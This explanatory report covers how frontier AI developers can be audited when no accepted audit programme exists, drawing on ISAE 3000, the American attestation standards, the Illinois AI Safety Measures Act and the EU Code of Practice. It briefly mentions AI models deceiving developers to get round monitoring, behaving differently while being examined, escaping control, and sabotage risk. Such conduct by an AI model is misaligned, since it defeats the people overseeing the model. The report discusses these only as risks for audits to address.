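# Auditing frontier AI systems when no accepted audit programme exists

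## What an audit needs, and what is missing for frontier AI

An audit is an independent examination of a subject against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. Company accounts, food suppliers, factories and computer security are all audited. In 2026 lawmakers and AI companies began to extend the practice to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. In July Illinois became the first US state to require third-party audits of AI models, starting in 2028, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (DLA Piper, 2026). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). No organisation has yet issued an accepted list of the steps those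 auditors should carry out.

### The parties and parts of an audit

Most of the basic vocabulary of auditing comes from the *International Framework for Assurance Engagements*, published by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes international rules for auditors. An audit has three parties: the auditor, who examines the subject; the auditee, here the AI developer, who is responsible for the subject; and the people who will rely on the report. This last group must include someone other than the auditee, because an audit is meant to raise someone else's confidence.

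An auditor whose report will go on a public website cannot know everyone who will read it. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) advises auditors to accept such work only if they can at least picture a typical reader. ICAEW's *Structuring Assurance Engagements* warns that without a typical reader in mind, the auditor may be unable to tell whether the criteria are suitable. For example, an insurer pricing a policy for an AI developer and a state attorney general checking the developer's compliance with a statute could reasonably want different criteria.

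Besides its parties, an audit has a subject, criteria, evidence, a conclusion and a report. The subject can be almost anything that people can identify and measure consistently, such as a company's finances, its greenhouse gas emissions or its compliance with a law. Criteria are the benchmarks for judging it. The IAASB does not accept vague descriptions of expectations as criteria, and this matters a good deal in AI. An auditor cannot assess a developer's claim that its model is "safe" until somebody defines "safe", but can check a claim that staff ran a named set of tests before release. Evidence has to be sufficient in quantity and adequate in quality, and more evidence may not make up for poor quality. The conclusion is the auditor's judgement of the subject against the criteria. The auditor gives it in a written report, and readers must be able to find out which criteria the auditor used.

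In an attestation engagement, the auditee measures the subject and usually publishes the result, as a company does with its annual accounts, and the auditor checks that statement. In a direct engagement, the auditor also does the measuring. Either form could work for a frontier developer. The company might publish a claim that it followed its own safety rules and ask an auditor to test the claim, or the auditor might work out from the records whether it did. ICAEW warns that there is little point in starting an engagement if managers cannot support their own position with evidence.

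### Standard, criteria and programme

People often use the word "standard" for three different things. An audit standard sets rules for how the auditor plans, performs, documents and reports the work, whatever the subject. Criteria are what the subject is judged against. An audit programme is the list of specific steps an auditor carries out on one kind of subject.

An ordinary financial audit shows how they fit together. Suppose a retailer reports that it holds £40 million of stock. Under International Financial Reporting Standards, which are criteria despite their name, the retailer must value that stock at the lower of its cost and what it would fetch after selling expenses. The International Standards on Auditing require the auditor to identify where the accounts are most likely to be materially wrong, through fraud or error, and to gather enough good evidence about those places. The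 programme turns these requirements into a list of tasks: attend the year-end count, recount a sample of shelves, trace the counts into the stock ledger, compare unit costs with supplier invoices, and look for goods that sold below cost soon after the year ended.

Without the valuation rule, the auditor could count every box in the warehouse and still have no basis for saying that £40 million is right. Without the audit standard, a reader could not tell whether the auditor had recounted a sensible sample or looked at only one shelf. Losing the programme would do less damage, because a competent auditor could work out the steps from the rule and the standard. But that would be slow, and a second firm might well choose different steps.

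| | What it governs | Audit of a retailer's accounts | Audit of a frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit standard | The auditor's conduct | International Standards on Auditing | General standards apply |
| Criteria | The subject | International Financial Reporting Standards | In part: statutes and developers' own frameworks |
| Audit programme | The steps for this kind of subject | Established steps for stock, sales, payroll and so on | No accepted version |

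The lack of an accepted audit programme does not by itself rule out an audit. Under the IAASB framework, the auditor decides the nature, timing and extent of the steps, and may have to add more if new information differs significantly from the plan's assumptions. When the parties agree the steps in advance and the auditor only reports the findings from each one, the work is an agreed-upon procedures engagement. The auditor gives no conclusion, and under the framework the report should not use the word "audit" in a way that could mislead readers.

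### What frontier AI has and what it lacks

General audit standards apply to frontier AI. The IAASB's ISAE 3000 covers subjects that have no standard of their own, and ICAEW lists information security, regulatory compliance and risk management systems among the subjects auditors can examine under it.

The position on criteria is more mixed, and two definitions help to explain it. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, defines a frontier model as a broadly capable AI model trained using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. It defines a frontier AI framework as a developer's documented protocols for assessing, managing and mitigating catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious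 injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage, for instance by giving expert help with a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a frontier system as a general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. The two definitions can cover different models. A large model from several years ago would still meet the Illinois definition after it had fallen well behind, and a new model trained very efficiently might match the leaders while staying under the Illinois threshold. An auditor needs to know which definition applies before deciding which of a company's models the audit covers.

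The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes a typical framework as having two stages. Staff first assess whether a model has a dangerous capability, then whether the mitigations, such as filters that block certain requests, are good enough for a model with that capability. An auditor can use such a framework as criteria, since the IAASB accepts even an internal code of conduct as a less formal kind of criteria.

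The weakness of auditing a developer against its own framework is that the developer wrote the standard. California's frontier AI law deliberately leaves companies to design their own risk management and makes public bodies responsible for verifying it. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) support this approach in *Trust but Verify*, but say the state still needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. An audit against the developer's own framework can establish that the developer kept its promises, but not that they were the right promises. Brundage and colleagues therefore make auditing depend on a meaningful set of safety and security standards for companies, with strong incentives to comply.

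Frontier AI auditing clearly lacks an accepted programme. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reported in September 2026 that no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves. The White House accord that the six companies signed later that month calls for an outside auditor or evaluator but, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out, has no detailed technical standards for what that person must test. In California, the governor asked a group of experts to advise by November on matters including whether to set standards for an adequate AI audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

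Some of this reluctance is reasonable. A detailed list of tests for AI models could be out of date within months, and auditors who follow an outdated list may miss what matters. NIST, the US standards agency, cited the pace of change as its reason for keeping specific methods out of its planned draft standard on AI testing. The UK government's AI Security Institute is still working with developers on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", in the words of its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

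The lack of an accepted audit programme already affects outside testers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release and got four, as NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation groups have adopted, says 20 business days or more are often necessary. SecureBio cut the scope of its work and disclosed the shortfall. The voluntary standard helped readers see the problem but did not get SecureBio the other 16 days.

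### Audits, evaluations and red-teaming

SecureBio's work was an evaluation, as is much of what people now call AI auditing. Auditing and evaluation are different jobs, but the accord treats them as interchangeable in its promise of "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

In a capability evaluation, testers give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses to find out, for example, how much it could help someone break into a computer network. Many evaluations run automatically, often with a second AI model scoring the responses. Guidance for capability evaluations is further along than guidance for audits. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) contains advice on running automated tests, written by an international network of government AI institutes. In red-teaming,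 which is more like a controlled attack, testers try to make a model misbehave or to get round its safeguards, and they change tactics as they learn what works.

Either can supply evidence for an audit but is not itself an audit, because a test score does not show whether the company did what it was supposed to do. If a model scores below a developer's danger threshold on a biology test, an evaluator could stop there. An auditor would want to know whether the developer tested the same model it released, whether anyone moved the threshold after seeing the result, and who had the authority to stop the release.

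Brundage and colleagues give the fullest definition of frontier AI auditing. They use "assessment" as the umbrella term for verification, which means confirming that a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. A frontier AI audit combines the two. Independent outsiders verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. Much current work does not meet the access condition. When the team surveyed the field in December 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary customer. They mostly did one-off assessments, and they examined models far more than the way companies govern risk.

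The team therefore wrote that frontier AI auditing in their sense "does not yet exist". They also counted a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report by the evaluation group METR among the first audits at the lowest of their four proposed AI Assurance Levels. The two statements are compatible if the definition describes the mature practice and the METR review is an early and partial case of it.

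### Eight years of waiting for a standard

Auditors noticed the gap long before frontier developers became the concern. *Auditing Artificial Intelligence* (2018), published by ISACA, a professional association for people who audit information technology, told members that no mature framework for auditing AI existed. It advised them to proceed anyway by defining the scope and objectives, considering the risks, and listing each risk beside its related controls in a table called a risk and control matrix. Until more specific standards arrived, auditors could adapt existing frameworks, chiefly ISACA's own COBIT 2019 for the governance of information technology. The paper reminded them that they had managed in much the same way when cloud computing was new.

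Two years later, Bone (2020) observed in *Auditing Artificial Intelligence* that neither the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants nor the Institute of Internal Auditors had yet issued formal standards for auditing AI systems. Bone proposed six areas, including cybersecurity and outside vendors, for auditors to consider in the risk assessment until professional standards and procedures appeared, and argued against using a single framework for all cases.

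This early advice holds up well as a way of working, but it was written for auditors inside ordinary companies that buy or build AI to run some part of the business. ISACA could therefore tell them to concentrate on controls and governance and leave the algorithms to model specialists. At a frontier developer, the model's behaviour is a large part of what worries outsiders. An audit that looked only at governance would leave out much of the subject, so the audit team needs to include model specialists.

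In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still described the standards for third-party assessment as nascent. That month, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to work on auditing standards. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that AVERI does no audits itself. Brundage told Kahn that in the meantime the companies "kind of write their own rules".

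The demand for audits has since grown faster than the work on methods. Under the deadlines that Stan reported in December, the six companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, but the minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls are not due until 31 January 2027. An auditor could therefore be under contract for a month before the company has settled what its controls should achieve. The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits.

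An auditor who accepts such an engagement has to build the programme while carrying it out. The auditor starts with the general standards that bind any auditor, then turns to criteria that fit this developer. The two parties next agree on the scope, the access and the level of assurance. The auditor can then assess the risks and record the factors behind them, design tests, gather evidence, and report a conclusion. This requires an auditor with enough independence and skill, which is hard to find in so small a field. Other industries have also required audits before anyone had settled the methods, and their experience is relevant to how the improvised steps of these first engagements might become an accepted standard.

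## Finding the audit standards that already apply

The Illinois audit requirement comes from the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The Act requires auditors to work in a way "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but does not name those standards, so an auditor has to work out which ones qualify and how well they suit a developer of frontier models.

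### The audit duty in Illinois

The duty falls on large frontier developers, meaning companies that train, or start to train, a model above the Act's computing threshold and that had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates. A smaller company that trains an equally large model must publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents, but does not need an auditor. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, a large developer must hire an independent third-party auditor every year. It can instead comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent, but only if that document requires audits substantially as strict.

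Section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's enacted text calls for an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section". *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a guide from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), describes the audit more broadly, as covering the developer's obligations under the whole Act. Section 10 deals with the developer's framework, transparency reports for new models, regular summaries of risk from internal use, and false statements. The duties to report incidents to the state and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so a company could in principle report a serious incident late and still get a favourable audit report. The auditor would probably look at incidents to some extent anyway, because the framework has to describe how the company identifies and responds to them.

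Section 10 still gives the auditor plenty to do. A developer must publish its framework and comply with it, so its own promises become legal requirements for the auditor to test. The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, so the auditor may have to compare public claims with internal records. The audit report must also include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls (the measures it uses to prevent or detect failures), including whether it has given senior staff real power to implement the framework.

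A developer that does not have the audit done faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can bring the case. The same limits apply to a developer that breaks its own framework. The penalty section in the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill covers only developers, not auditors who do the job badly. The developer would therefore face the penalty if the attorney general decided it had bought the wrong kind of engagement.

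The framework duty and the audit duty begin on the same day, so an auditor hired on 1 January 2028 would have no record of compliance with the Illinois framework requirements to examine. The Act doesn't set the period that an audit must cover or a deadline for finishing the first one, so the parties will have to settle both. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the duty starts.

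### The objection that no standards exist

Industry groups told legislators that nobody could comply with the bill's audit provisions. Bos (2026), writing for NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, argued in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that no generally accepted auditing standards existed for frontier model safety, that no recognised body certified or licensed auditors, and that the bill had no method for evaluating compliance. Bos wrote that developers would have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards" or risk the penalties. Bos asked the House to remove the audit provisions, or at least delay them until a study had shown that the auditing infrastructure could exist.

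The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) made a milder version of the argument in its letter to the governor, *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), which called the audits premature rather than impossible. CCIA wanted Illinois to find out first whether credible auditors existed, what standards they would apply, how to keep their work consistent and whether they needed licences. It pointed to Virginia and Connecticut, which had chosen to study the subject before imposing a requirement. Virginia's study covers whether objective metrics exist at all.

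*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, called the industry argument weak. Developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and the centre expects the law to speed up work on expertise and methods. The paper also described the audit as relatively modest, because the auditor checks a company against its own framework and does not judge the model's capabilities or the adequacy of its safeguards. That description leaves out the assessment of internal controls and the rule on false statements, but the Act does not require an auditor to certify a model as safe.

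Much of this dispute comes from treating audit standards and criteria as the same thing. General audit standards already exist. Bos objected that the bill had no standards for what audits should assess, but those are criteria, and section 10 supplies many of them. For example, a developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. An auditor can check the deadline by comparing the dates of the change and the publication, which requires no special methodology for frontier AI.

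The complaint about vagueness is stronger, although two of Bos's three examples were out of date. In testimony dated 26 May, Bos objected to a ban on deploying models that pose "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and to a definition of child safety risk. Neither appears in the bill the Senate had passed five days earlier, or in the Act. The third example, "meaningful" human oversight, remains in the definition of catastrophic risk, and the Act does not explain it. Vague wording in a developer's framework is likely to cause auditors more trouble than vague wording in the Act, because most of the specific promises are in the framework. NYU Stern concedes that several labs make commitments too vague to audit, such as a statement that the company "may" seek outside expert input, which holds whether or not the company seeks any.

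Worry about unqualified auditors led to changes in the bill. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that the Senate Republican leader, John Curran, complained on 13 May that nothing in it would stop his "next-door neighbor" from doing the audit. The following week the Senate adopted amendments specifying who could do the audit, and Curran became a co-sponsor. The trade group TechNet still objected that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations". Auditors do that in every engagement, and their standards require them to exercise professional judgement and document the basis for it.

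It is harder to argue that enough auditors can do this work. Many accounting firms already offer AI risk assessments, according to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*. The Journal of Accountancy reported that the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, has partnered on an assurance certification for AI systems and agents. But neither shows that a firm can audit a frontier model's developer. The objectors are right that no accepted audit programme exists, but that alone does not prevent an audit.

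The Act's use of "generally accepted auditing standards" raises another problem, because American accountants normally use the phrase to mean the rules for auditing financial statements, which would be of little use for checking a safety framework. The sensible reading also includes the standards for independent examinations of other subjects. NYU Stern proposes that the state's emergency management agency issue non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit, which could settle this point with little effort. Until then, auditors should name the standard they followed in the description of methodology that the Act requires in their reports.

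### ISAE 3000

The most obvious candidate is the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). Before accepting the work, the auditor must have no reason to doubt the team's independence, be satisfied that the team is competent, find the criteria suitable, and expect to get the evidence needed. During the work, the auditor considers materiality, which is how serious an error or deviation must be to matter to readers. The auditor then learns enough about the subject to see where serious errors are likely, and gathers evidence about those areas.

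If the criteria are unsuitable, or the auditor cannot get the evidence, the auditor must ask the client to change the terms. If the client cannot, the auditor must decline to do the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires the auditor to accept it. This exception probably does not help, because the Illinois Act requires developers to hire an auditor but does not require any particular firm to accept. Even where the exception applies, the report cannot claim to follow ISAE 3000. Careful auditors could therefore turn down a developer whose framework consists mostly of terms like "may" and "where appropriate", and the developer would still be required to have an audit. This gives developers a reason to write more specific frameworks.

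People who are not accountants can also use ISAE 3000 if they follow ethical rules and firm-wide quality controls at least as demanding as those for accountants. The person in charge must have assurance skills "developed through extensive training and practical application" and know enough about the subject to take responsibility for the conclusion. A group that evaluates AI models is likely to have too little assurance training, while an accounting firm is likely to know too little about AI.

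An auditor who brings in specialists must still check their competence and objectivity, understand enough of their field, and decide whether their work is adequate. For example, an accountant who cannot follow a biology evaluation cannot simply attach the biologist's report. The IAASB (2026) has amended ISAE 3000 in connection with new ethics rules on outside experts, effective 15 December 2026.

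ISAE 3000 gives the least guidance where frontier models differ most from other audit subjects. Auditors must consider whether their evidence is reliable, but the standard was not written to explain what makes a capability test reliable. Unlike someone counting boxes in a warehouse, an AI auditor cannot always assume that the subject behaves the same way while it is being examined, and the Illinois Act's list of critical safety incidents includes a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring. Materiality is also difficult to judge. An accountant can often set a threshold in money, whereas an AI auditor may have to decide whether one missed test matters when the risk is a rare catastrophe.

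### The American attestation standards

The AICPA's own standards for work of this kind have section numbers beginning with AT-C. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026) describes them as building blocks. AT-C 105 applies to every engagement. The auditor then adds a section for the type of work, which is AT-C 205 for an examination, which gives reasonable assurance; AT-C 210 for a review, which gives limited assurance; or AT-C 215 for agreed-upon procedures. Some subjects have a further section. AI has none, but AT-C 315, on compliance, looks relevant to an audit of a developer's compliance with the Illinois Act.

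*Providing flexibility to CPAs*, from the Minnesota accountants' society (MNCPA), explains that a certified public accountant (CPA) cannot do an ordinary examination, under AT-C 205, unless the company first provides a written assertion about the subject. Here, the company would state that it complied with section 10. The AICPA later added direct examinations, under AT-C 206, partly because companies may find it hard to make such assertions about new or complex subjects.

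A direct examination may not be available for checking a frontier AI developer's compliance, even though the format sounds ideal. An auditor cannot use AT-C 206, the standard for direct examinations, for a subject that has its own section, and compliance has one, AT-C 315. If AT-C 315 applies, the developer will have to put its claim of compliance in writing. The Illinois Act separately prohibits materially false statements about compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, so whoever signs the claim has good reason to check the facts first.

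The American standards also rule out a cheaper option that ISAE 3000 allows. Under AT-C 210, an accountant may not perform a review of internal control or of compliance with a law. An American accounting firm working on the Illinois audit would therefore have to choose between an examination and agreed-upon procedures.

In other respects, the American standards have the same gaps as ISAE 3000. They cover planning and reporting but not how to test a model. The AICPA also writes them for CPAs, so an AI evaluation group would have to team up with an accounting firm to use them. A proposed revision would strengthen the rules on assessing risk in examinations, including the risks of fraud and lawbreaking, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026). It would apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 June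 2029, too late for the first Illinois audits.

### ISRS 4400 and agreed-upon procedures

The IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020), the international counterpart of AT-C 215, covers agreed-upon procedures. The client must acknowledge that the procedures are appropriate for the purpose, and the parties must describe each one clearly enough to prevent different interpretations.

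For example, one step might be to list every change to a developer's framework during 2028, with the dates it was made and published. The auditor would report the dates, but readers would have to judge for themselves whether an unpublished change was "material", so that the 30-day rule applied.

This method works well for facts that two competent people would record the same way, but badly for most questions people ask about frontier AI. "Decide whether the safeguards were adequate" could not be an agreed-upon procedure, because the result would be an opinion. The client could replace it with ten factual checks, but a developer might pass all ten and still have poor safeguards.

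### Standards from government, internal audit and certification

Auditors of American government programmes follow *Government Auditing Standards*, published by the US Government Accountability Office and known as the Yellow Book. It covers financial audits, attestation work and performance audits. In a performance audit, the auditor compares what happened with what should have happened, then looks for the cause and the effect. The Illinois Act similarly requires an explanation of each deviation and any recommendations for improvement. The Yellow Book also requires continuing training for auditors and regular outside reviews of audit organisations. An AI auditor could borrow the Yellow Book's way of writing up findings, but the standards were designed for public money and programmes and contain no tests for AI models.

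The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards*, in force since January 2025, are for auditors who serve the organisation they examine. They require an internal audit team to have a mandate from the board, plan its work around the organisation's risks and have an outside assessment of its quality at least every five years. A frontier developer would benefit from such a team, which could test safety controls all year instead of once. The team cannot supply the independent third-party audit that Illinois requires, but it can make that audit easier, because under ISAE 3000 the outside auditor must ask whether an internal audit team exists and what it has found.

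ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets rules for bodies that certify AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation runs its AI work. These bodies audit a company against another standard, ISO/IEC 42001, and certify it if it meets the criteria. ISO/IEC 42006 adds to the general ISO rules for certifiers by requiring them to have people who understand AI and to allow enough time for the audit.

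Certification can show that a developer has an orderly way of identifying and managing AI risks, but not that a particular model is safe or that the company kept the promises in its own framework. A developer could have a well-run management system and still choose a danger threshold that outsiders would consider far too high. The certificate may also cover only part of the company, so readers should check its scope.

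### Reasonable and limited assurance

Under ISAE 3000, an auditor who gives reasonable assurance has reduced audit risk to an acceptably low level. Audit risk is the chance that the auditor reaches a favourable conclusion that is wrong in an important way. Limited assurance allows a higher risk, but the work must still raise readers' confidence by a clearly noticeable amount. The IAASB does not set a percentage for either level.

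The two levels also involve different work. For reasonable assurance, the auditor assesses the risks of serious error, studies the relevant controls and confirms that they exist, which takes more than interviewing staff. If the conclusion depends on a control, the auditor must test whether that control worked in practice. For limited assurance, the auditor identifies and examines the areas where serious errors are likely, but does not have to evaluate the controls. If something suggests a serious error, the auditor must keep investigating until it is clear whether there is one.

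Suppose a framework requires a security team to approve every transfer of unreleased model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. For limited assurance, the auditor might interview the team, read the policy and look at some approvals. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would probably also obtain the full list of transfers from the computer logs, check that the list was complete and look for transfers without approval, which a review of approvals alone could not reveal.

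Limited assurance may save less money for a frontier developer than for company accounts. Much of a financial review consists of asking questions and comparing figures, such as this year's profit margin with last year's. Questions alone are not enough for limited assurance, and according to the Journal of Accountancy, an accountant needs other procedures when the subject is not financial or numerical. A safety framework has few figures to compare, so the auditor will have to spend time on documents and logs at either level of assurance.

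### Who chooses the steps, and who bears the risk

| Engagement | What the auditor may conclude | Who chooses the steps | Who bears the risk of a poor choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | A positive opinion, such as that the developer complied in all material respects | The auditor | Mainly the auditor |
| Limited assurance | That nothing found suggests a material failure to comply | The auditor | The auditor, though readers accept a higher chance of a missed failure |
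| Agreed-upon procedures | Nothing beyond the factual findings | The auditor and the client together | The client and anyone who relies on the findings |
| Certification | That a management system meets ISO/IEC 42001 | The certification body, within ISO rules | The certification body, and readers who assume the certificate covers more than it does |

The rules for agreed-upon procedures used to give readers more protection. Under *AT Section 201* from the PCAOB, the US regulator of public-company audits, specified readers take responsibility for whether the steps are sufficient, and only they may use the report. The AICPA dropped that requirement from its standard in 2019. Journal of Accountancy's *More flexibility for agreed-upon procedures* (2020) illustrates the change with a landlord who wants an accountant to check a rental property's maintenance expenses. Tenants who wanted to use the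 report previously had to agree to the steps, but now the landlord's agreement is enough and anyone may read the report.

In an agreed-upon procedures engagement under ISRS 4400, a frontier developer would help choose the procedures used to test its own conduct, and the public would have to notice any that were missing. The auditor is responsible for carrying out the procedures correctly and reporting the findings accurately. It must also refuse the engagement if it knows the procedures are inappropriate for the purpose, which gives some protection against useless ones. But the auditor may not know, especially in a field with no accepted audit programme for comparison.

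Agreed-upon procedures fit best when a knowledgeable reader wants specific facts. For instance, an insurer might ask for a fixed set of checks on a developer's security records before pricing a policy. These procedures would also suit part of a trial audit in 2027, when a developer mainly wants to know whether its records are complete.

Limited assurance is a sensible choice for a voluntary first audit, particularly if the developer's controls are too new to test over a full year. Reasonable assurance is worth the extra cost when outsiders will rely heavily on the conclusion, but it needs specific commitments and good records. Certification makes sense when a customer wants to know whether a supplier manages AI in an organised way.

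### Would agreed-upon procedures satisfy the Illinois Act?

An agreed-upon procedures engagement under ISRS 4400 would probably not satisfy the Act. The Act requires an "independent audit", and the IAASB states that agreed-upon procedures are not an audit, a review or any other kind of assurance engagement. The audit report must also describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" and assess its internal controls in detail. Both require judgements, but findings under ISRS 4400 cannot include opinions or conclusions.

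A developer would have a weak case for arguing that a long enough list of factual findings is sufficient, even though the Act never defines "audit" and asks only for a "description" of compliance. The Act gives the auditor the task of deciding, for example, whether three late publications still count as substantial compliance, and a list of findings would leave that undecided. No court has considered the point because the duty has not yet begun, but the developer would be risking a penalty to save on fees.

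It is less clear whether limited assurance is enough, because the Act does not specify a level. A firm working under ISAE 3000 could argue that it is. But the firm could hardly write a detailed assessment of the controls without evaluating them, and after adding that work, it would have done much of what reasonable assurance requires. Reasonable assurance under ISAE 3000 or an examination under AT-C 205 is therefore the safer choice for the Illinois audit. The auditor can still use agreed-upon procedures for simple factual checks, as long as it reports them separately and takes responsibility for the overall conclusion.

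## Choosing criteria to audit against

ISAE 3000 requires suitable criteria, which have five characteristics that ICAEW takes from the IAASB's framework. Relevant criteria lead to a conclusion that helps readers make decisions. An insurer pricing cover for stolen model weights, for example, would learn little from an audit of the developer's reporting deadlines. Complete criteria leave out nothing that could change the conclusion. A rule that a company must test whether its models can help with biological weapons is incomplete if it has no deadline, because a test run long after release would satisfy it.

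Reliable criteria lead similarly qualified auditors to reasonably consistent results. Neutral criteria do not bias the conclusion in anyone's favour. Understandable criteria are clear enough that people will not read them in significantly different ways. Reliability and understandability overlap, but a criterion can be reliable without being understandable, for example if specialists all apply a term the same way but an insurer misreads it.

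The auditor uses professional judgement to decide how much each characteristic matters in each engagement. Criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, so the auditor cannot make up for unsuitable criteria by offering the lower level. *SAAEPS 1* (2018), guidance on sustainability reports from the South African audit regulator IRBA, covers how auditors should document their decision that criteria are suitable. Auditors of AI systems should keep a similar record because others are likely to question their choice of criteria.

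### The main candidates

A developer's own frontier AI framework is usually the most relevant source of criteria, because it contains the promises that outsiders want to check. It is weakest on neutrality, because the company chose what to promise. Frameworks also vary widely in completeness. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that one required regular third-party security audits for highly capable models, others did not mention auditing, and some companies had no public framework. An audit against the framework alone would not reveal a serious risk that the company overlooked.

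State law has the advantage that the auditee did not write it. DLA Piper describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as very similar apart from the Illinois audit, so nearly the same criteria could work in all three states. California's law, like the Illinois Act, requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework (Morrison Foerster, 2025). An auditor can easily check whether a transparency report was published no later than the model it describes and has all the required contents.

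Section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's Act lists ten topics that a framework must cover, so an auditor can check whether any are missing. But the developer only has to describe its approach to each topic, so a framework with a very high danger threshold would satisfy the Act just as well as one with a low threshold.

Some statutory duties also depend on the developer's own definitions. Illinois requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, and the developer's framework must explain how the company decides which models qualify. DLA Piper (2025) points out that California's law does not define a "material modification" to a framework. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, includes the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California makes in implementing the law.

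California could eventually supply other criteria. The Secretary of State recorded SB 813 as an enacted statute on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The law concerns independent verification organisations, which are AI auditors designated by the state. A California State Assembly analysis of the earlier bill described audits against state law and audits against an "advanced safety standard". If such a standard turns out to be specific, auditors would have criteria that neither they nor the developers wrote.

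The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes into more detail about managing risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission's overview, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, confirms that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the Code, xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not listed as a signatory.

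Several of the Code's requirements would make good criteria with little change. A developer must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must give every update to the framework a version number, a date and an explanation of the changes. Its report on a model must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

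The Code's terms on independent external evaluation are harder to audit. Qualified outsiders must evaluate a model before it goes on the market, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. The second is for a company that looked early for qualified evaluators but could not appoint any. That company must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. An auditor could verify the search quite easily, for instance by confirming that the company kept a public call open for 20 business days.

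Evaluators must also receive adequate access, information, time and resources. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate time for most risks and methods. For access, it only lists possibilities to provide "as appropriate", such as the model's written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. Its glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, so two competent auditors could disagree about whether access to the model without its reasoning was adequate.

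The exception for similarly safe models could cover many releases. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer training Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the developer can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku, it has few specific tasks left for them. An auditor would therefore need to check the comparison between the models carefully. The auditor should also not present a favourable conclusion on the Code as proof of compliance with the AI Act because, under the Code, adherence is not conclusive evidence of it.

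NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 apply to organisations of all kinds. NIST's framework lists desirable outcomes under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. ISO/IEC 42001 lets the organisation choose and justify its controls. Both are useful for finding gaps in a developer's framework, but neither defines when a model is too dangerous to release. ICAEW considers a similar standard for information security, ISO/IEC 27001, unsuitable for assurance until somebody converts it into control objectives for the particular organisation, and NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 need the same conversion.

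For most audits, the developer's framework and the applicable state law are a sensible starting point. The auditor can then use selected parts of the EU Code to judge what the framework should contain.

### When the developer wrote the criteria

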